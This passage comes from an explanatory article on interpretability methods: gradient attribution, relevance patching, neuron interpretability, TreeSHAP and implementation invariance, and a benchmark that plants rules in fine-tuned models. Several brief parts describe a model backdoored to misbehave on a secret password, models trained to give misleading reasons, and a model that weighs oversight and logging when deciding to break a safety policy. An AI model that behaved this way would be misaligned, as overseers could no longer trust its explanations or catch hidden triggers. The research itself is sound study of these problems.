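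A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Network A's gradient for x1 is 0 at (3, 1), but lowering x1 all the way to 0 reduces the output from 2 to 1. A variant called integrated gradients often helps by averaging the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. In this case, x1 is larger than x2 at every point after (0, 0) on the line to (3, 1), so the gradient for x1 is 0 there. Integrated gradients therefore also attributes 0 to x1, whereas its Shapley value was 0.5.

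Activation patching measures the influence of internal parts directly. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes. For example, network A's hidden values are 4 and 2 in a first run on (3, 1), and 4 and 0 in a second run on (1, 3). Copying the first hidden value changes nothing, but copying the second raises the output from 2 to 4, so the second hidden value accounts for the whole difference in output between the two runs.

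In a large model this requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients:

```
estimated effect = (a_second − a_original) × gradient
```

For the second hidden value in network A, the estimate is (0 − 2) × (−1) = 2, which is exact. In deep networks, such estimates can be badly wrong because the gradient may change a lot between the original activation and its replacement.

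Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the first factor of this formula and replaces the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the new factor from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the parts that produced it, working backward layer by layer and keeping the total the same. In network A at (3, 1), the output is 4 − 2, so the hidden units get relevance of 4 and −2. The first unit's value is 3 + 1, so its relevance splits into 3 for x1 and 1 for x2. The second unit's value is 3 − 1, so its −2 splits into −3 for x1 and 1 for x2. The totals are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. These equal the gradients times the inputs, so the method offers no advantage in a network this simple.

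RelP has special rules for transformer calculations that would otherwise make the total credit wrong. It treats attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers as constants. When a model multiplies two values, ordinary gradients would credit each with the full product, so RelP credits each with half.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts followed patterns such as "After B and A went to the shop, B gave a book to A", and the second prompt in each pair had the names swapped. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, which is no better than guessing, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The difference was also large for the residual stream. These results come from one simple task with short sentences, and RelP might be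 less accurate on longer or less regular texts.

RelP scores components or inputs but doesn't show what they represent. For example, a high score for an MLP in layer 12 doesn't show which fact the MLP supplied. Probes and descriptions indicate what is represented, but not whether it affects the decision. In tests with planted rules, Zhong and colleagues found that gradients followed the decision, while most other readouts mainly reflected which fields and values were present. An investigator may want to use gradients to find the parts that matter and then another tool to interpret them.

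### What one neuron does

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Early attempts to label neurons in language models also had little success. A 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure.

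Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so one neuron can have two poles with different jobs.

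On this view, many odd combinations arise because training extends what a neuron originally detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of its strongest inputs would look arbitrary to anyone who hadn't seen the intermediate steps. According to a newsroomamerica.com report on the essay (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

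The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Cammarata acknowledges this and describes the number as a rough guide. Researchers can accept explanations too easily, because almost any two pictures share some shape. A good explanation should also predict the neuron's response to new inputs, such as other V shapes.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this kind on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, Qwen's loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly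 on a small share of its neurons at any moment. They add that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons write to the residual stream. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the stream, so it can push in only one direction or the opposite one. They read these lists with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the evangelist, author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

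This result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different texts without ever contributing both at once. Shone and Dunlap answer the objection that neurons respond to unrelated inputs by showing that a neuron's outputs can still be consistent. Their count also relies on the Jacobian lens, so it could miss a second concept that the lens doesn't detect.

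Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method that uses the neurons directly. This finding and the older theory of superposition may partly concern different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where they have more need for compression, but that doing so in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If that is right, sparse autoencoders could remain useful for the residual stream even if MLPs don't need them.

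Readable neurons would still leave a lot to explain. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The two claims are compatible, since someone could know what every neuron represents without knowing how the model works. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

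### How much carries over to another model

Wang and colleagues treated "model-specific" as a yes-or-no label that depends on whether a tool uses intermediate data. Some tools that use this data work on almost any neural network, while others work on just one.

| Tool | What the model must have | What researchers must make for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Gradients | Nothing |
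| Linear probe | Activations | A probe, usually from labelled examples |
| Logit lens | A residual stream and an unembedding matrix | Nothing |
| Relevance patching | Layers of types that the rules cover | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | The autoencoder and its labels |
| Circuit tracing | A transformer's MLPs and attention heads | Transcoders and their labels |
| Activation oracle | A language model's activations | The oracle |
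| Natural-language autoencoder | A language model's activations | The verbalizer and reconstructor |

Gradient saliency is the least model-specific of these tools. It works on any model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, so it would fail on the iris decision tree. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe gradient-based methods as model-agnostic, and Cheng and colleagues describe DECE the same way. The logit lens and relevance patching require particular components found in transformers. A new design with unfamiliar layers might need new rules, but none of these tools requires any training.

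The second column of the table doesn't predict the third. A sparse autoencoder requires very little of a model's design, since any layer of any neural network has activations, but each trained autoencoder is specific to one layer of one model. Goodfire trained one on Llama-3-8B, and the procedure could have been repeated on other models, but the features and labels were of no direct use for them.

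Two networks can compute the same function with their internals arranged differently. Suppose we swap the two hidden units in network A, along with their weights. Every output stays the same, but the activations for the input (3, 1) are now 2 and 4 instead of 4 and 2. A probe built for the original network could use the rule that a positive second activation means x1 is larger than x2. That rule fails in the swapped network at (1, 3), because the second activation is now the sum of the inputs. Gradients with respect to the inputs are the same in both networks. Separately trained language models differ in more complicated ways, and usually also in what they have learned.

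The shared transformer design therefore mainly helps researchers reuse programs and procedures. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. Karvonen and colleagues used much the same method to make activation oracles for three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5, but they trained a new oracle for each model.

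Fine-tuned versions of a model are an exception, because further training starts from the existing weights and often leaves most of the model's internal arrangement intact. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and used it on fine-tuned variants without retraining it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between versions of Claude, though they didn't study this carefully. One oracle can thus work for a family of models, which is useful because companies release many variants of the same model. Heavy retraining could presumably change the internals enough to make the oracle unreliable.

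Single neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use them to detect harmful text without any training, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Each new model still needs its own neuron descriptions, because neurons with the same number in different models are unrelated.

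The computing time needed to remake the trained parts varies widely. An oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, and one for a model with 70 billion took 90 processor-hours. The main training stage of a natural-language autoencoder for a model with 27 billion parameters took 576 processor-hours, or a day and a half on 16 such processors. Researchers therefore tend to choose models for which others have already trained these parts. Zhong and colleagues picked Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, partly because sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools for it already existed.

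## What separates model-specific from model-agnostic methods

Researchers don't always agree on which methods are model-agnostic, and a single paper sometimes classifies the same method both ways. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies that tested explanations of medical decision software with people. Its abstract reports that over 80% of the studies used model-agnostic methods "such as SHAP and Grad-CAM", but its definitions list Grad-CAM as model-specific, so it's unclear what the 80% measures. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from the activations in an image network's last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients, so it can't run on a decision tree.

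The usual definition causes this confusion because it merges two questions. The first, access, is whether a person can run the method with only queries or needs the model's weights, activations or gradients. The second, dependence, is whether the method's result depends only on which output the model gives for each input, or also on how the model computes it. Two small networks show that these questions can have different answers.

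### Two networks with the same outputs

Network B has three hidden units where network A has two:

```
h1 = max(0, x2)
h2 = max(0, x1)
h3 = max(0, x1 − x2)
z  = h1 + h2 − h3
```

When neither input is negative, h1 equals x2 and h2 equals x1, so network B returns x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 − x2). Network A returns the same value, because its first hidden unit adds the two inputs and its second hidden unit is the same as network B's third. The table compares the two networks at the input (3, 1).

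| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values | 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients for x1, x2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Output after switching off each hidden unit in turn | −2, 4 | 1, −1, 4 |

Programs usually compute gradients by working backward through a network's internals. But gradients describe only how the output responds to the inputs, so they are the same for both networks. A tester with black-box access can estimate them with two extra queries. Raising x1 to 3.1 leaves the output at 2, and raising x2 to 1.1 gives 2.2, so the estimated gradients are 0 for x1 and 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 for x2.

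Researchers ablate, or switch off, a hidden unit by setting its value to zero and finishing the calculation. The results differ between the two networks, and nobody could predict them from any set of queries. Ablation therefore requires access to the internals and also describes them, whereas computing the gradient uses them only for convenience.

A method that needs only black-box access can describe a network's input-output function but not its implementation. If two networks compute the same function in different ways, the method will send both the same inputs, get the same outputs, and reach the same conclusion (assuming that any random choices are also the same). A method that reads internals may describe either the function or the implementation.

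Access to a model's internals can greatly reduce the computation needed to find a gradient. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs if each pixel is one number, so estimating the gradient from outputs alone takes 10,000 extra queries, while a program with access to the internals needs one forward and one backward pass. A tester without that access also needs precise outputs, because a small change to an input rarely changes a label such as "high" or "low".

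### When the implementation matters

Distinguishing between networks whose outputs always match can be useful because they can behave differently after more training. Suppose a developer wants the output at (3, 1) to be 2.4 instead of 2, and changes only the output weights, each in proportion to the value of its hidden unit. In network A, these weights go from 1 and −1 to 1.08 and −0.96. In network B, they go from 1, 1 and −1 to about 1.03, 1.09 and −0.94. Both networks now return 2.4 at (3, 1). At (1, 3), where both originally returned 4, network A now returns 4.32 and network B returns 4.17.

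The networks agree on non-negative inputs but can differ on others. For the input (−1, 3), network A returns 2 and network B returns 3. Someone who had tested both on thousands of non-negative inputs would have no reason to expect this, but it is easy to see from the formulas. Inspecting internals can therefore help people predict what a model will do under conditions they haven't tested or can't test yet.

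### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned the distinction into a formal requirement for methods that score input features. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. A method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same scores. They argue that attributing an output means dividing credit for it among the inputs, which doesn't involve the network's design. Training can also end at different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and users wouldn't want that to change the explanation.

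Gradients satisfy implementation invariance, and so do integrated gradients, which average gradients along a line from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME satisfies the axiom because LIME only queries the model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an input.

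DeepLIFT does not satisfy the axiom. It compares every unit's value with its value at a baseline input and passes these differences backward through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues tested it on two equivalent networks:

```
f = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
g = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))
```

The formulas for f and g are the same calculation when x1 is at least 1, and both return 0 when x1 is less than 1. At (3, 1), both return 1. We compute DeepLIFT's scores at this point using (0, 0) as the baseline. In g, the x1 part adds 2 and the x2 part subtracts 1, for a net change of 1. The output also rises by 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. In f, x1 adds 3 and x2 subtracts 1, which raises the sum from −1 to 1. The output rises only from 0 to 1, half as much, so DeepLIFT halves both scores to 1.5 and −0.5. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

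Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also gave f and g different scores. Networks A and B can't reveal this problem because both consist of rectified linear units with no added constants. Sarpong and Commey explain that in such networks, the basic version of LRP gives each input its gradient times its value, so A and B both get scores of 0 and 2 at (3, 1).

Relevance patching, which builds on LRP, breaks the axiom even without added constants because it splits the credit for a product equally between the two values multiplied. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets a credit of 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 instead, although the output is the same. This matters less when researchers use relevance patching to score internal components, because the axiom covers only scores for inputs. Networks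 A and B have different numbers of components, so their component scores can't be compared one to one.

Methods that read weights directly are especially likely to fail. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a method that looks for interactions between features in a network's first layer, which can differ greatly between equivalent networks. For instance, network A may have two hidden units that both combine x1 with x2, while an equivalent network B has three hidden units, only one of which does. Counting these units would suggest that the features interact more in network A, even though both networks compute the same function.

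Even a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy the axiom. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy it but can give different scores. For a network that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

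Whether failing the axiom is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which facts led to the rejection, and the answer shouldn't change because an engineer rewrote the program. A developer about to retrain the model may need the information an invariant method leaves out.

### Shapley values from the structure of trees

TreeSHAP shows how much time a method can save by reading a model's internals. Like KernelSHAP, it aims to compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that computing these values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model with many features. Restricting the problem to decision trees makes an exact and fast method possible.

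The slow method walks down the tree once for each set of features, treating only those features as present. If a node tests a present feature, the walk follows the branch that matches the example's value. If the feature is absent, the walk follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training examples. With M features, this takes 2^M walks.

TreeSHAP makes one walk for all the sets together. At each question it records what proportion of the sets would continue down each branch. It keeps a separate record for each size of set, because the weight of a set in the Shapley formula depends on its size. This works because a leaf's value depends only on the few features on the path to it. The costs, up to a constant factor, are:

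```
one walk per set:   T × L × M × 2^M
TreeSHAP:           T × L × D²
```

T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, and D the greatest depth. One model in *Explainable AI for Trees* used 333 features and 2,300 trees to predict kidney failure. Each tree was at most five questions deep, so it had at most 32 leaves. For one prediction from this model, TreeSHAP's formula gives about 1.8 million steps, while the formula for separate walks gives a 108-digit number.

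Sampling, as KernelSHAP does, avoids this computation without reading the trees, but the scores then vary between runs. By the same paper's estimate, getting stable scores for its kidney experiments by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, and scores for how pairs of features interact would have taken over three years. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes an even faster algorithm than TreeSHAP, which reduces the D² factor in the running time to D.

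### Two meanings of a missing feature

TreeSHAP refers to two methods that differ in how they handle absent features. The path-dependent version uses the weighted average described above. The interventional version fills in absent features from a set of R background examples, as KernelSHAP does by default, and takes T × L × R steps.

A small invented example shows why the choice matters. A lender has records of 100 people. Forty have both a high income and a long employment history, 40 have neither, ten have only the income and ten have only the history. A decision tree approves people who have both. It can ask about income first and then history, or the other way round, with the same decisions for everyone. These are the scores for someone it approves:

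| Method | Tree that asks about income first | Tree that asks about history first |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Income 0.45, history 0.15 | Income 0.15, history 0.45 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Income 0.30, history 0.30 | Income 0.30, history 0.30 |

In the tree that splits on income first, the path-dependent version starts from an average approval rate of 0.4. If only income is present, it follows the high-income branch, where 40 of the 50 people have a long history, and returns 0.8. If only history is present, it averages over both income branches and returns 0.5. With both present, it returns 1. Income therefore adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. The interventional version returns 0.5 when either feature is present alone, because half of all 100 people have a high income and half have a long history.

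Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove the general point with another pair of trees that compute the same function. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently in the two trees for a substantial share of the data. They point out that US lenders have to tell declined applicants the main factors behind a decision, so a change in ranking could change the reasons an applicant receives. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two equivalent trees whose scores for the same feature have opposite signs.

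Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't satisfy implementation invariance, but the interventional version does. Sarpong and Commey say TreeSHAP has this property without distinguishing between the two versions. The path-dependent version was meant to fill in absent features with values that suit the ones present, but Filom and colleagues show that it doesn't do this reliably, even with a very large dataset. The main advantage of the path-dependent version is that it needs no background examples.

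Filom and colleagues also found a way to compute the interventional scores without background examples for trees in which all questions at the same depth are identical. Their algorithm calculates the scores for every leaf in advance and stores them in a table, so explaining a new prediction mostly means looking up the right rows. Although the algorithm relies heavily on the model's internals and can accurately be called "model-specific", that label is misleading for the scores it estimates, because they depend only on the model's function and the data.

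### What queries cannot establish

Even unlimited queries on non-negative inputs couldn't distinguish network A from network B. With limited queries, a tester also can't be certain what function a network computes. For example, a developer could add a few hidden units to network A that change its output only when x1 is between 2.500 and 2.501. Any test that didn't use a value of x1 in that range would miss them.

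Random testing can still put an upper bound on how common a fault is. If 10,000 random queries reveal no fault, a tester can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 0.03% of similar inputs. A service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The bound also doesn't cover other kinds of input. For example, someone could train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret password of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, so ordinary prompts would hardly ever contain the right one.

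These limits are weaker when the tester knows something about the model's form. A linear formula with two inputs has only three constants, so a tester who knows the model has this form can find them all with three well-chosen queries. But large neural networks are so flexible that knowing their general form rules out very little.

Weights can support conclusions about every input at once. In network A, whenever x2 isn't negative, x1 + x2 is at least as large as x1 − x2, so the first hidden value is at least as large as the second and the output can't be negative. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no set of queries could do. Such proofs become very hard for large networks, so having a language model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can rule out a hidden password.

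### Several circuits for one behaviour

Explanations based on internals also have limits. A circuit is a set of components that reproduces some behaviour of a model while the other components are switched off. There may be several circuits for the same behaviour, although researchers often speak of finding "the" circuit.

Suppose an engineer builds a network that contains both A and B and returns the larger of their outputs. The outputs are always equal for non-negative inputs, so switching off either one alone changes nothing. Each is a circuit that reproduces every output exactly, but one starts by adding the inputs and the other starts by processing them separately. A researcher who found only one of them would accurately describe how the network could produce its outputs, but would miss that it also produces them in another way. Switching off components one at a time is even more misleading,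 because each one appears unnecessary.

Two circuits can also look equally good because the test inputs are too similar. Suppose the owner of network B reports "high" when z exceeds 1, and a researcher tests it on pairs in which both numbers are above 1 or both are below 0.5. The first hidden unit alone, which passes on x2, reproduces every label, and so does the second alone, which passes on x1. The two circuits lead to opposite conclusions about which input matters. More varied inputs rule out both circuits, since the network gives "low" for (3, 0.2) where the second unit alone gives "high", and "high" for (0.3, 0.8) where the first unit alone gives "low".

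Researchers have found similar ambiguity in real models. Sarpong and Commey describe studies of attention weights, which set how much a transformer takes from each earlier token. Different attention weights could produce the same or nearly the same predictions, so the predictions don't determine the weights. Some researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation of a model's answer, but they are at best one plausible explanation among several.

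Ablation can also put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Switching off network A's first hidden unit at (3, 1) gives −2, although the intact network can't return a negative number for any permitted input. This result describes the ablated network, so researchers need a separate argument that it reveals something about the intact one. LIME and KernelSHAP have a similar problem with impossible inputs.

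Internals are still useful despite redundant circuits and unnatural states. But because of these problems, a researcher should test a circuit on varied inputs and look for other circuits before calling one the explanation.

### Cases that are hard to place

Casper and colleagues count the probabilities behind a language model's next word as grey-box access, because many users can't see them. A method that uses these probabilities may need unusual permissions, but it still describes the model's outputs rather than its implementation. Counting probabilities as outputs also changes which models compute the same function. If two models always choose the same next word, but one gives it 51% probability and the other 99%, they are equivalent to a user who sees only the word and different to one who sees the probabilities. A claim of implementation invariance therefore needs to specify what counts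 as the output.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, text or image. Some companies sell access to models that only turn texts into embeddings, so the embedding is the model's output. The same list would be an internal value if a classifier computed it on the way to a label.

Embeddings also complicate gradients for language models, because tools such as Zhong and colleagues' saliency tool measure how the output changes with each token's embedding. If a developer doubles every number in the embeddings and halves the weights that multiply them, the model gives the same output for every text, but the gradients are half as large. Rescaling only some of the numbers in this way can even change the ranking of the words. For integrated gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, and acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to a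 valid input. The method therefore depends partly on how the network responds to inputs that no user can type.

A chain of thought is output when the model writes it, but each new word then becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers can edit a step, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. This experiment resembles ablation if they treat the whole process from question to answer as one function, but it is a change of input if they treat the model as a function that predicts one word at a time. Both views are reasonable, but researchers need to choose one before they can say whether two models are equivalent. Models that give the same answers with different reasoning are equivalent only if the reasoning doesn't count as output.

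Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Zhong and colleagues treat the reply as black-box evidence, and they trained models to show how little it may have to do with the decision. To get an explanation, they write the model's decision followed by "because" and let the model complete the sentence. In one of their illustrations, a model uses the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk to decide whether to break a safety policy. A faithful explanation cites those three facts, while an unfaithful one attributes the same decision to the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request and a trust score.

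A model's explanation is a separate output that its decisions don't determine. Two models can make all the same decisions and explain each one differently, so checking the decisions can't confirm that an explanation describes how the model decided. But a researcher can test what the explanation predicts. If a model attributes a decision to the trust score, changing only that score should sometimes change the decision. When explanations are accurate, inspecting internals may add little. Zhong and colleagues prove that a reading of internals can improve predictions only if it contains information that the other evidence lacks.

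### Grouping by features, training data or components

Zhang and colleagues propose grouping methods by what they attribute a model's behaviour to. Feature attribution scores parts of an input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores internal parts such as neurons or layers. Unlike a grouping by inputs, internals and outputs, this one separates the training data from the input a user supplies, and treats the output as the thing to explain rather than another thing to inspect.

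They argue that three separate research communities have developed much the same techniques, as this selection from their examples shows:

| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one thing | Covering part of an image | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Shapley value | KernelSHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient saliency | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
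| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, and COAR fits a linear model that predicts the output from which components are switched on. LIME and datamodels also fit a weighted sum to the results of many experiments, in which each input feature (for LIME) or training example (for datamodels) is either present or absent. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work showing that eight feature-attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the model near one input with a simpler function. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error. Some of the eight read gradients and others use only queries, which is more evidence that the access a method needs is a poor guide to what it describes.

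This view could help researchers borrow ideas. Empty cells in the full table suggest methods to try, and an improvement in sampling for one kind of Shapley value might work for another. Methods that use the same technique also have the same problems. For example, removing things one at a time misses the joint effects of two words in a prompt, two copies of a training example or two redundant circuits.

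The same technique can produce scores with different meanings. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values of the input features at (3, 1) are 0.5 and 1.5 in both network A and network B. If we use the same formula to divide the output among the hidden units, network A's units get 4 and −2, while network B's get 1, 3 and −2. Feature scores usually describe the function, with exceptions such as DeepLIFT and path-dependent TreeSHAP, while component scores always describe a particular implementation. Data attribution also depends on the implementation, because equivalent networks can respond differently to the same training, as A and B did when the developer corrected their output at (3, 1). The proposal is more informative than the label "model-agnostic" about whether scores describe the function or the implementation.

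The distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods is a limited guide to how much access and computation a method needs. Removing a word from a prompt takes one query, removing a component requires control of the model's internals, and removing a training example may require retraining the model. Datamodels don't require access to a model's internals, but only someone who can train many versions of the model can use them.

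The proposal also covers only part of interpretability research, because it was made for attribution, which estimates how much each factor contributed to an output. A probe that detects French, a sparse autoencoder that lists active concepts and a map of mislabelled photographs describe a model or its data without making such estimates. Researchers can combine these tools with attribution, for example by measuring how much each concept affects an answer, but the proposal has no obvious category for the descriptions themselves.

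## Experiments with planted rules, flaws and secrets

Knowing what a tool's results describe doesn't tell us whether they help anyone understand a model. Their usefulness is hard to test on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows for certain why it behaves as it does. If relevance patching points to one reason for a decision and the model's own explanation gives another, researchers can't look up which is correct. Many researchers therefore plant a rule, a flaw or a secret in a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted, and count how often the investigator finds it with each tool. They call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

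An investigator can also learn a lot just by querying the model. A model with a planted secret might reveal it when asked, and an investigator who also had a sparse autoencoder might wrongly credit the autoencoder. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the "elicitation confounder" and designed their benchmark, Pando, to control for it.

### Rules that a model may or may not explain

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or breaking a safety policy. Every input lists ten fields, of which five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as a price. Each model learned its own randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A one-field rule might be to buy any car built in 2010 or earlier. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule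 on more than 95% of new inputs.

A third of the models learned to answer only yes or no. Another third also learned to give the true reasons for each answer. The rest learned to give false reasons, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one.

The investigator was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for the same inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often the pair correctly predicted the fine-tuned model's answer.

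| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

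Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful and was slightly counterproductive when they were misleading. Relevance patching scored about 79% in all three groups, so it would be the better choice for an auditor who doesn't know whether to trust a model's explanations. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing never changed the result by much more than two points, and usually lowered it.

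The benefit of relevance patching depended on how hard the rule was. Among models that gave no explanations, the examples alone gave 94.4% accuracy on one-field rules, which left little room for improvement. On two-field rules, relevance patching raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. On four-field rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. The tool also helped more when there were fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, it beat the examples alone by about ten points.

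Relevance patching mainly helped GPT-5.1 identify the right fields. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields in each written rule with F1, which is high only if the rule names most of the true fields and few false ones. F1 rose from 61.6% to 78.4% in the group without explanations. GPT-5.1 still had to work out the exact thresholds from ten examples, which is probably why accuracy rose much less.

A simple program did nearly as well without reading the model's internals or using a language model. It generated many random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and had them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. Its gain was roughly half that of relevance patching in the first two groups and nearly equal to it in the third. The program had an advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the hidden rule was a decision tree.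 That knowledge seems to have helped almost as much as access to the model's gradients.

### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues' proof that a reading of internals must add information to improve predictions also limits the size of the improvement:

```
0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )
```

- Y is the model's answer, yes or no, to a new input X.
- D is the list of examples the investigator has seen, and V is the model's own explanation.
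- W is the tool's output.
- Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the evidence in brackets and the new input.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms.

The difference can't be negative because the best predictor can ignore W. The proof of the upper limit starts from the fact that the best predictor always gives the more probable answer, so its accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. Learning W changes this probability, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much a given amount of information can change a probability.

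Suppose the examples and the explanation leave "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the tool's output then makes one of them 60% likely. The best predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool has supplied 0.0201 nats, so the formula limits the gain to √(0.5 × 0.0201) = 0.1003, or just over 10 points, which is almost exactly the actual gain. The limit can also be far higher than the actual gain. Suppose "yes" is already 90% likely and the tool's output changes this to 80% or 100%, with equal chances. The best guess is "yes" either way, so accuracy doesn't improve, but the formula gives a limit of 19 points.

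If a model's explanation already reveals the whole rule, the limit for an ideal predictor is zero. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because no investigator in the table had both an explanation and a tool's output.

GPT-5.1 also evidently didn't use all the information in the ten examples, since the voting program made better predictions from them. A tool that adds no information in the formal sense could therefore still help GPT-5.1 by drawing attention to a pattern it had overlooked, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the tool found something the examples lacked.

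### Why gradients helped in Pando

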